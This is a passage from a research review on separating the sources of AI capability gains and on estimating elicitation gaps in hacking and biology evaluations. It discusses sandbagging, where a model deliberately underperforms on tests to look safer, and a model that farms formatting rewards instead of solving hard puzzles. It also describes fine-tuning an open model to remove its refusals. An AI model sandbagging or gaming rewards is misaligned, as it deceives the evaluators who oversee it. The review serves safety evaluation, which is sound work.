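RL inside a scaffold links the effects of the two more tightly. Kim and colleagues trained some models with a richer scaffold and others with the plainest one, then gave the second group the richer scaffold for the test. With one common RL method, the 7-billion-weight model scored 22.5 points lower when it got the richest scaffold only after training than when it had that scaffold during training. The researchers also renamed and regrouped the tools without changing what the tools could do. RL in the plainest scaffold reduced the share of tasks the same model completed with the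 new tools from 13.5% to 2.7%.

Developers of commercial agents have the same problem. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a programming model, describes how RL in a single harness often teaches a model to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. If the command format changes, the model writes many more commands that the software can't read. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training across many small harnesses, including some for cyber tasks, to avoid this, so developers can partly control how strongly RL and the harness interact.

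How well a model's gains carry over to a new scaffold also depends on the type of training. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained models with RL in one scaffold and tested them in others. The RL models beat the original models in every scaffold, while models fine-tuned on worked examples often failed. In one unfamiliar scaffold, the RL version of a 30-billion-parameter model produced a valid submission 83.9% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the fine-tuned version.

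The value of a scaffold also varies with the task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 configurations of models and harnesses on three benchmarks. The best harness varied by benchmark for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models, but not for Kimi. *Cyber Model Arena* reports results from the security company Wiz's own hacking benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 23.9% of the tasks on finding vulnerabilities in code when it ran in OpenCode, but only 1.3% in Google's Gemini CLI. On web API tasks, it did slightly better in Gemini CLI (31.6%) than in OpenCode (28.9%). A single figure for the scaffold's effect on hacking would hide this difference.

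Finally, the same improvement can count as scaffolding in one model and as post-training in the next. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) points out that behaviour that starts in a scaffold can later be trained into the weights. For example, a developer might write a planning prompt for one model, then train the next to plan without it.

### How large the interactions are

Sometimes the effects of the causes add up. *CoTrace* (2026) alternately improved a Qwen model with 9 billion weights and its harness, then tested the combinations on 102 command-line tasks. The original model and harness solved 78 tasks, either improvement alone raised this to 82, and both together raised it to 86. The interaction is 86 − 82 − 82 + 78 = 0, so each improvement added four tasks with or without the other. Repeated runs varied by about two tasks, which could hide a small interaction.

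The result did not hold on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. The final fine-tuned model scored 10 points below the original when both ran in an outside harness, but the gap was about 2 points when each ran in the harness chosen for it.

Qi, He and colleagues (2026), in *VACE*, improved the same Qwen model and its harness separately and together. Their average scores on two tests were:

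| | Questions about documents | Office workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and harness | 32.1% | 50.3% |
| New harness only | 35.3% | 61.6% |
| RL only | 38.8% | 66.1% |
| Both, keeping a new harness only if it scored better | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Both, keeping every new harness | 40.7% | 68.3% |

On the document questions, the separate gains add up to 9.9 points, while the more selective joint method gained 13.2. On the workflows, the separate gains add up to 27.2 points, while the same joint method gained 24.9. The interaction was therefore positive on one test and negative on the other. When the researchers kept every new harness, the joint gain was smaller than the sum on both tests. Joint training produced different weights and harnesses from the separate runs, so these results don't show the effect of combining the separately produced weights and harnesses. With only 109 document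 questions, a difference of 3 points could also be chance.

Dividing the gain into shares was harmless in *CoTrace*'s main test but would have been badly misleading in Kim and colleagues' experiments, so these studies don't support the claim that shares are always meaningless.

### What a full crossing would measure

Defenders of attribution can reply that researchers can measure interactions like any other effect. The standard method is a full factorial design, which tests every combination of the causes. With an old and a new version of each of the four causes, there are 16 combinations. From their scores, researchers can calculate an overall average, four separate effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction.

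To measure the interaction between the base model and post-training, evaluators would repeat the calculation above, which gave 25 points, for each of the four combinations of scaffold and budget. The average of the four results is the pairwise interaction. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the scaffold or the budget changes how much the effect of post-training depends on the base model.

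Liu tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts. For the smaller Llama model on the question-answering test, a formula that only added up the parts' effects explained 87% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit, while one that included pairwise interactions explained 75%. This favours attributing gains to individual parts, but it is weak evidence that interactions were absent, because the second formula had 16 numbers to fit from 32 scores. The parts' contributions also changed with the task. The Shapley value of self-review was 0.004 on this test and 0.065 on mathematics questions.

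Even when a study tests each of its models with each of its scaffolds, the results depend on which models and scaffolds it includes. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested three models with two scaffolds in eight areas of science. Models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The researchers credit the "base model", but they tested finished models, so the 41.4% includes the effects of post-training. Both scaffolds were also fairly simple, while the models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing a wider range of scaffolds could have raised the scaffold's share. The measured interaction between a model and its harness also depends on which other models are included. In *Harness-Bench*, leaving out one of the ten models cut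 this interaction for another model from 4.6 points to 1.9.

### Narrower questions, and who can answer them

Many decisions don't need all 16 cells. To find out whether a gain would exist without the new base, a developer needs only one extra model, the old base with the new post-training. In the invented example, that model scores 25%, so 35 of the 50 points depend on the new base. The new base with the old post-training scores 20%, so 40 points depend on the new post-training. These figures add up to 75 because both include the 25-point interaction. Each correctly measures how much of the gain would disappear without one of the changes, but they are not shares of the total.

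For a closed model, outsiders can fill only half of the full design:

| Base | Post-training | Who can test it with both scaffolds and both budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Anyone with access to the old model |
| New | New | Anyone with access to the new model |
| Old | New | Only the developer |
| New | Old | Only the developer |

Outsiders can therefore test whether a gain would exist without the new scaffold or the larger budget, but not whether it would exist without the new base. To test that, the developer has to build the two missing hybrids. It already has both bases, so it doesn't need another pretraining run, but repeating a large RL run may still be expensive. Separating the effect of a base model's size from the effect of its data quality would also require new pretraining.

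Researchers can do more with small or open models. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) varied each stage of training separately by using models with only 100 million weights. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets outside researchers run RL on open models inside harnesses such as Codex. The compute needed still rises quickly. Kim and colleagues used about 1,800 hours on H200 chips to cross three scaffolds with two RL methods and four sets of training tasks, for just two small models.

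A developer that builds the hybrids must also decide what counts as the same post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that RL works best on tasks just beyond what the base model can already do. Tasks chosen for the new base may therefore be too hard for the old one. The developer may underestimate the old base if it keeps those tasks, but switching to easier ones changes the post-training. Training the old base both ways would show how much this choice affects the result.

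## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

Zhang and colleagues found that RL works best just beyond a base model's existing abilities, but this doesn't show where the new successes come from. Suppose a base model solves a hacking task once in 500 attempts, and after RL it succeeds half the time. An evaluator who sampled the base model enough times would have had warning of the jump. But if the base model could never have solved the task and RL taught it how, even a very thorough test of the base model would have missed the danger. The claim that pretraining sets the ceiling implies the first case, while the post-training view also allows the second.

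### Sampling the base model many times

Researchers usually test this with pass@k. They take problems that the RL-trained model solves, run the base model on each one *k* times, and check whether it ever succeeds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. On 29 school-level problems, the model's default answer was wrong before RL and right afterward. When the researchers sampled the base model repeatedly on the same 29 problems, they got these results:

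| Attempts per problem (*k*) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could already solve all 29 problems, but a tester who looked only at its default answers would have given it a score of zero. Most of the gain from short RL training in this study came from putting answers in the required format.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the same kind of test on many models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of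 its RL-trained version at 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. RL had made the model more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, but less likely to solve some that it had rarely solved before.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to generate the RL-trained model's answers. Those answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to generate, though this check covered only two competition problems. By contrast, a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from R1, a stronger model, kept scoring well above its base model as *k* grew, so post-training can add abilities even if the RL in these experiments did not.

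Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL would beat the base model, and suggested that RL with many rounds of interaction might produce new abilities. They also acknowledge that the starting models in programming and visual reasoning had already been through some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare RL with a true base model.

### Longer training and lucky guesses

One reply is that the RL runs were too short. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the argument from a 2025 project, ProRL, that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that the base model had not solved even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL showed this on visual puzzles made from letters, where the base model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that a model trained with RL in stages solved every problem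 in a synthetic family designed to require unfamiliar strategies. These results are counterexamples to the claim that RL never adds abilities, but they don't show how often it does so on ordinary tasks.

Another objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. They had another AI model check the reasoning several times. On ordinary pass@k, their base model caught up with its RL-trained version, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.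 The difference was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues read some of the base model's reasoning to check whether its correct answers were lucky guesses. Among the school-level problems that the model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. On AIME 2024 the count was 5 of 6, which is too few problems to settle much. Lucky guesses also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of checks. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' recovery in competition mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

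Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding only final answers still encourages sound reasoning. Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, *a* the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and *b* the same chance for flawed reasoning. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts, which here is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. With σ as the spread of rewards in the group, the average advantage of an attempt with correct reasoning is

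(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)/σ

This is positive whenever *a* is greater than *b*, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But the proof requires some correct reasoning at the start, because if *p* is zero, the group contains no correct attempt to reinforce. The argument explains how RL could make rare good reasoning common, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' main claim.

### Reweighting what a model can already reach

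In 2026, two papers argued that the dispute needed a better question. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from a common form of RL that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from the one it started as. They borrow the mathematics of free energy in physics, where a system balances low energy against high entropy. Here a high reward plays the part of low energy, and staying close to the original model plays the part of entropy. The best balance is

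*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × e^(*R*(*y*)/β)

where *p*₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is the probability after training, *R*(*y*) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The formula allows very sudden jumps. Suppose the starting model gives a wrong answer 1,000 times as often as the right one, the rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes it 22 times as common as the wrong one. On a test that allows one attempt, this would look like a major new skill, even though the model could already produce the right answer before training. Training would not raise the probability of an answer that started at zero.

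Language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu use a looser boundary, a model's "accessible support", which is the set of behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget. Elicitation makes behaviours inside that set more likely, while creation extends the set. Both RL and fine-tuning can do either. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may extend the set, and RL that stays close to its starting point may not.

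Li and Liu treat long reasoning and multi-step tool use as a harder case, in which the model must complete a series of unlikely steps before it earns any reward. They argue that reward alone can't reliably get the model through those steps, so the developer has to change how it explores, for example by rewarding partial progress, adding a search procedure or letting the model learn from its environment.

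The paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments, and its boundary between elicitation and creation depends on how many attempts a tester can run. A task that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts is accessible to a tester who can run 50,000 attempts, but not to one who can run 100. The same RL run could then count as elicitation for the first tester and creation for the second. The distinction therefore gives no single answer about what RL does, but it suits safety testing, where the practical issue is whether a test within the evaluator's budget would have given a warning.

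### Knowing the steps without finding the path

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring the base model in two ways before RL. The first is pass@k at the largest practical *k*, which estimates how often the model finds a complete solution. The second tests whether the model can carry out each step when someone tells it which step to do and supplies the intermediate result. The score for this test is the model's success rate on its worst step, since one unreliable step can ruin the whole solution.

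If a model can do each step of a task and sometimes finds full solutions, RL should make those solutions more reliable. If it can do the steps but almost never combines them, RL might teach it to combine them, provided that it succeeds often enough during training to earn some reward. If it can't do one of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

Qu tested this on two simple operations with five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, starting again from 0 after 9. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu gave three small models different training beforehand, then put them all through the same RL. These are their pass@64 scores before and after RL on 150 problems kept out of training:

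| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Models that had learned both operations separately could perform either one almost perfectly, yet two of the three gained nothing from RL because they never produced a full solution to reward. Adding 100 examples of combining the operations was enough for RL to start working. In several cases RL then raised pass@64 by a lot, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. RL could therefore let a model solve more problems within 64 attempts, but only if the model already succeeded occasionally.

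A pass@64 of zero on a test set can falsely reassure evaluators. Before RL, the Gemma model solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but after RL it solved half of them. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, and these few successes were enough to learn from.

The second measurement worked less well. Some models that had never practised the second operation alone learned to use it from 300 combined examples, but almost always failed when asked to perform it by itself. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that testing individual steps improves predictions beyond pass@k. The models were also tiny, and the steps were known in advance, which is rarely true of real problems.

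### Tasks with many chained steps

Large-*k* sampling is much less informative for long hacking tasks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If a model had an 80% chance of completing each step and the steps were independent, it would finish the range about once in 1,260 attempts, and would have only an 8% chance of finishing at least once in 100 attempts. At 95% per step, it would finish about one attempt in five. Real steps are not independent and agents can retry some of them, but a model could still go from near zero to regular success by becoming more reliable at steps it can already do.

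Studies of agents suggest that RL can add abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) varied both the number of attempts and the number of turns per attempt. On tasks that required tools, the RL-trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, whereas in mathematics such leads tend to disappear.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar advantage, but only when the agent had enough turns. With eight attempts per task, a model with 4 billion weights scored:

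| Task | Quarter of the turns, before → after RL | All turns, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating a grid | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| Programming | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| Calling software tools | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| Querying databases | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

A tester with a tight turn limit would have concluded that RL had no effect or made performance worse. To find out what had changed, the researchers put both models in identical situations partway through a task. The RL-trained model chose the better next action in only 47% of programming situations and 43% of grid situations. Right after a mistake, however, it chose better in about two-thirds of cases on both tasks, so it had learned mainly to recover and keep going.

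Zhu and colleagues also found that the RL-trained model's individual actions were almost as plausible under the original model as the original model's own actions, but complete successful runs were far more typical of the RL-trained model. This fits the idea that RL combines steps the original model can already take into complete sequences it would hardly ever produce. None of these tasks involved hacking, though. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* also reports losses, which show that post-training can put some tasks out of reach.

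For a long hacking task, a base model's score of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model will remain harmless after RL. Qu suggests a more sensitive test, in which evaluators give the model the first part of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the rest. On a cyber range, evaluators could start the model at several points along the attack. If it completes most sections but never the whole range, a jump after RL would be unsurprising. Qin and colleagues' method for testing base models as agents already does part of this by supplying the first three steps.

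### Training open models on hacking exercises

The clearest before-and-after scores for CTFs come from fine-tuning. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, collected 486 successful runs by two larger open models, which sometimes had hints from published solutions. They removed the hints and fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on the runs. Every model used the same scaffold, with at most 40 turns per attempt:

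| Model | InterCode CTF (high-school level) | NYU CTF Bench (university level) | Cybench (professional level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% → 53.8% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% |

These are large gains from very little data, and the scaffold can't explain them. But the scores are for a single attempt, so they don't show whether the original models would have solved the same exercises with hundreds of attempts. The models were also trained on runs from stronger models, a kind of post-training that did expand the range of problems a model could solve in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests. The largest model's average score rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, slightly above the 30.3% of DeepSeek-V3, the better of its two teachers.

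Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, instead used RL to train a Llama model with 8 billion weights on automatically generated code-breaking puzzles, with up to four uses of a programming tool per attempt. Its pass@8 on new puzzles rose to about 90%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 35% in one place and 10% in another. Part of the improvement came from the model learning to run its code. Before training, it often wrote a working program and then made up an answer without running it. On picoCTF, a broader set of exercises, the best versions reached only 18%, up from 10% or less, so most of the gain did not carry over.

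Muzsai and colleagues trained only on easy puzzles because the model solved the hard ones too rarely. On the hard puzzles, it learned to collect the small rewards for correct formatting and stopped trying to solve them. The same obstacle stopped two of Qu's models, though Muzsai's setting is closer to real hacking tests.

Other results point to further gains from specialised training. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a project that fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 1,000 worked examples of simulated attacks and more than doubled its completion rate on one benchmark, to 72.7%. Some training makes later scores harder to interpret. *Pentest-R1* (2025) describes RL inside InterCode CTF, so a high score on those exercises could partly reflect familiarity with them. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes generating separate exercises for training and testing to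 reduce this problem, but its evidence covers one small model and one type of task.

Developers of larger models have far more material for RL. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training a model to reproduce known software flaws. A public collection provides tens of thousands of confirmed cases that a computer can check. With that many tasks, a developer can start with ones the model sometimes solves and move on to harder ones as it improves. A base model's failure on the hardest tasks may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do after such training.

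## How far a fixed model can be pushed: estimating the elicitation gap

A finished model's score can mislead in the same way as a base model's, because it depends partly on how hard the testers tried. When testers spend a month on a new model after spending an afternoon on the old one, some of the jump between the two scores is a jump in testing effort. If *s* is a model's measured score and *g* is its elicitation gap, better elicitation would bring the score to *s* + *g*. The real gain between two models is then

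(*s*_new − *s*_old) + (*g*_new − *g*_old)

Suppose the old model scored 20% but could have reached 45% with better elicitation, while the new one scored 50% and could have reached 55%. The published gain is 30 points, but the real gain is 10. Unequal elicitation effort causes this distortion, since equal gaps would have cancelled out.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, describes a capability claim that doesn't say how the model was elicited as "really just a claim about a testing configuration." In hacking, the elicitation gap has sometimes been very large. GPT-4o's improvement on InterCode CTF implies a gap of at least 53 points in the original setup. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, argue that safety organisations, which usually do elicitation in-house, could also open it to outsiders. They ran AI tracks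 at two public CTF competitions, one of them with 400 teams.

### From better prompts to fine-tuning

Evaluators have to estimate the gap because it depends on a setup that nobody has found yet. They add stronger elicitation in stages and record how much the score rises. They usually begin with prompts and tools, which require few resources, and fine-tune the model if they have access to its weights.

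METR (2024) estimated this gap for GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and science questions. In the same simple scaffold, the base model succeeded 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded 30% of the time. METR then gave the post-trained version better prompts and more tools. In the most elaborate setup, the agent proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked the best one. These changes raised the success rate only to 38%, and the 8-point gain could have been due to chance.

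METR took this as tentative evidence that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has fine-tuned it competently. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and hacking tasks made up 2% of the total weight. Two popular open-source agents also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so an evaluator who had tried only those two would have found no gap.

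In guidelines from the same month, METR proposed a way to estimate the gap without doing all of the elicitation. Testers read the record of each failed attempt and sort the failures by cause:

- **Spurious failures** disappear with a small fix that would work on almost any task. The model may refuse to help, or a bug may cut off its instructions.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a technical concept.
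- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, a model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

Testers can repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. They try to fix real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, and any that remain in the final test still count as failures. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and 25 of its 60 failures are spurious. If testers count those 25 as successes, the score rises to 65%, which implies an elicitation gap of 25 points. This estimate can be too high, because a model that stops refusing a task may still get the answer wrong.

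METR called these rules informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. It also wanted evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and ideally to let another team try to find one.

### Misuse by people and surprises in use

The amount of elicitation needed depends on what the evaluator wants to rule out. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes.

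Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human attacker could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. A red team, a group of testers, plays the attackers. Judging the result mostly means comparing the team's people and resources with those of real attackers. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists combined, so if the team fails, the terrorists would probably fail too.

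Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if inputs in real use bring out something the tests did not. The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to look safer than it is. A large red team is less reassuring here, because the model may hide the relevant ability from all the contractors and show it only in real use.

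Setting an upper limit on what people could get a model to do is harder when the developer publishes its weights, because no red team can represent everyone who will ever work on the model, and elicitation methods keep improving after release. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond to the result.

### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

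When elicitation doesn't reveal an ability, either the model lacks it or the method failed. Researchers can distinguish these cases by hiding a known ability in a model and checking whether the method recovers it.

In one such experiment, researchers trained language models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems. Some models had an ordinary password lock, while others had a stronger one built with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing.

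On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability even from models with the stronger lock, especially when the researchers combined techniques such as putting solved examples in the prompt and writing the first words of the model's answer. Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, did not work. On the programming problems, only methods that changed the weights recovered the ability from models with the stronger lock. Fine-tuning worked, and so did training the model not to refuse. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever possible, and training away refusals when there are no good examples to fine-tune on.

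This is the best reason to treat fine-tuning as close to an upper bound, and to be wary of low scores from prompting alone on tasks that require long answers. But the researchers had created the locks themselves and knew what they were looking for. Redwood Research points out that a model that learned to sandbag by itself might do it differently. Such a test also can't show whether a method would find abilities beyond the level already observed.

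Fine-tuning can fall short for more ordinary reasons. Training on human demonstrations may teach a model to work like a person when it would do better with a method of its own. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. RL needs no demonstrations, but it can reward only strategies that the model tries. And if a developer has just ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training, a model that sandbags on only one of the other five might keep doing so.

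Fine-tuning can also overstate the ability a model already had, because it may teach new skills as well as reveal existing ones. The higher score is still valid for estimating the most that people could do with the model, since an attacker with the weights could do the same training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The clearest published attempt to push one model in both biology and hacking used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals of harmful requests, but developers of other open models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the released version refused. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned gpt-oss as they thought a capable attacker would, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

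Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good RL software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own RL methods, which few outsiders could match. In Redwood Research's terms, this is human-bounding elicitation, with OpenAI's researchers as the red team.

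The researchers first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and its scores on general science questions held up. They then trained one version on biology questions with a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges with a command line and a browser, using filters to block websites that contained solutions. Because the starting model had already been through extensive RL, they expected targeted improvements and no dramatic change in general ability.

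The baseline was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. The company's safety rules define "High" as the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

#### Biology: ended refusals and added ability

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. The baselines come from human experts, but not all by the same method:

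| Test | Expert baseline | Did the biology version reach it? | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | about 20% | yes | lower | within noise of all three |
| Specialist practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | no | 1 point higher | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published laboratory procedures) | 54% | no | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
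| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | no | lower | clearly higher |

In the first row, the released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them, whereas the biology version beat the experts. Wallace and colleagues also tested a version with the refusals trained away and no biology training. Its score separates the effect of ending refusals from the effect of the biology version's extra training and browsing. Without that comparison, the difference between the first two scores could be mistaken for a major new ability created by biology training.

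They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing. Refusals can't explain much on the other three tests, because the released model seldom refused those questions. Gains there must come mostly from browsing or better ability, which are hard to separate because the browser is part of the scaffold but RL made the model better at using it.

Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding errors in procedures, so the researchers built a training set for this skill. Even after this extra training, the model fell short of the expert baseline.

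SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests. On average the biology version performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), however, describes it as below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. If anything, the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss would add to existing danger, because equal effort could only have made the rivals look stronger. For the same reason, it is a poor measure of how dangerous the rivals were.

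Two attempts to find further gains failed. One was majority voting, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question many times and submits its most common answer. It did not improve the score on the practical-knowledge test. Voting helps when a model's mistakes are spread across several wrong answers and the right answer is still the most common one. If a model chooses the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, more votes make it more likely to submit the wrong answer.

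The other attempt concerned gpt-oss's pretraining data. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. If this had left gaps in the model's knowledge, an attacker might get a quick gain by restoring the material. OpenAI's o4-mini had similar general ability but no such cut to its biology data, so the researchers trained away its refusals too and compared it with gpt-oss. The two models scored similarly in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had little effect and that an attacker may not gain much by reversing it.

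This is weak evidence about filtering in general, because halving some datasets is a mild measure and the two models differ in other ways. The researchers still say that more pretraining on the removed documents might have raised the scores. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that stringent filtering weakened the targeted abilities of specialised protein models, though fine-tuning could sometimes restore them.

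#### Hacking: a small gain from a large effort

The extra training improved hacking very little. Wallace and colleagues kept professional-level CTFs out of training and used them for the final test. They counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The hacking-trained model did slightly better than the original, but within the margin of error. It finished 3 points behind o3, according to OpenAI's model card.

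The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium. No model completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that some succeeded with hints, while the model card, which covers the final release version, reports no successes even with hints.

The gain was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so ending refusals added nothing. The browser didn't help either. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, not from a lack of hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches. Its developers had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so training on more CTFs did little to fix these problems.

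Wallace and colleagues tried three other methods. They fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a stronger internal model. They also had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. Neither added more than 4 points. Finally, they estimated what more attempts would achieve, with the formula

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional CTFs. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide against a live system.

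Wei and colleagues had raised a smaller model's score on easier CTFs by more than 40% for less than $36, while a far larger budget produced little improvement here. Much of the difference comes from the starting points. Their baseline was one attempt by a model with little training as an agent, whereas OpenAI's was the best of 12 attempts by a model that had already been through extensive RL. The measured gap depends on the baseline test as well as the model, and it is smaller when that test is done carefully.

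The small gap may also be specific to models of that time. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that scores on its cyber ranges kept rising as the inference budget grew, for models released up to February 2026. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software and that their scaffolds were simple. A better scaffold might have helped with the weaknesses they found.

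### METR's review of the method

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth urgent one, while OpenAI counted nine as carried out.

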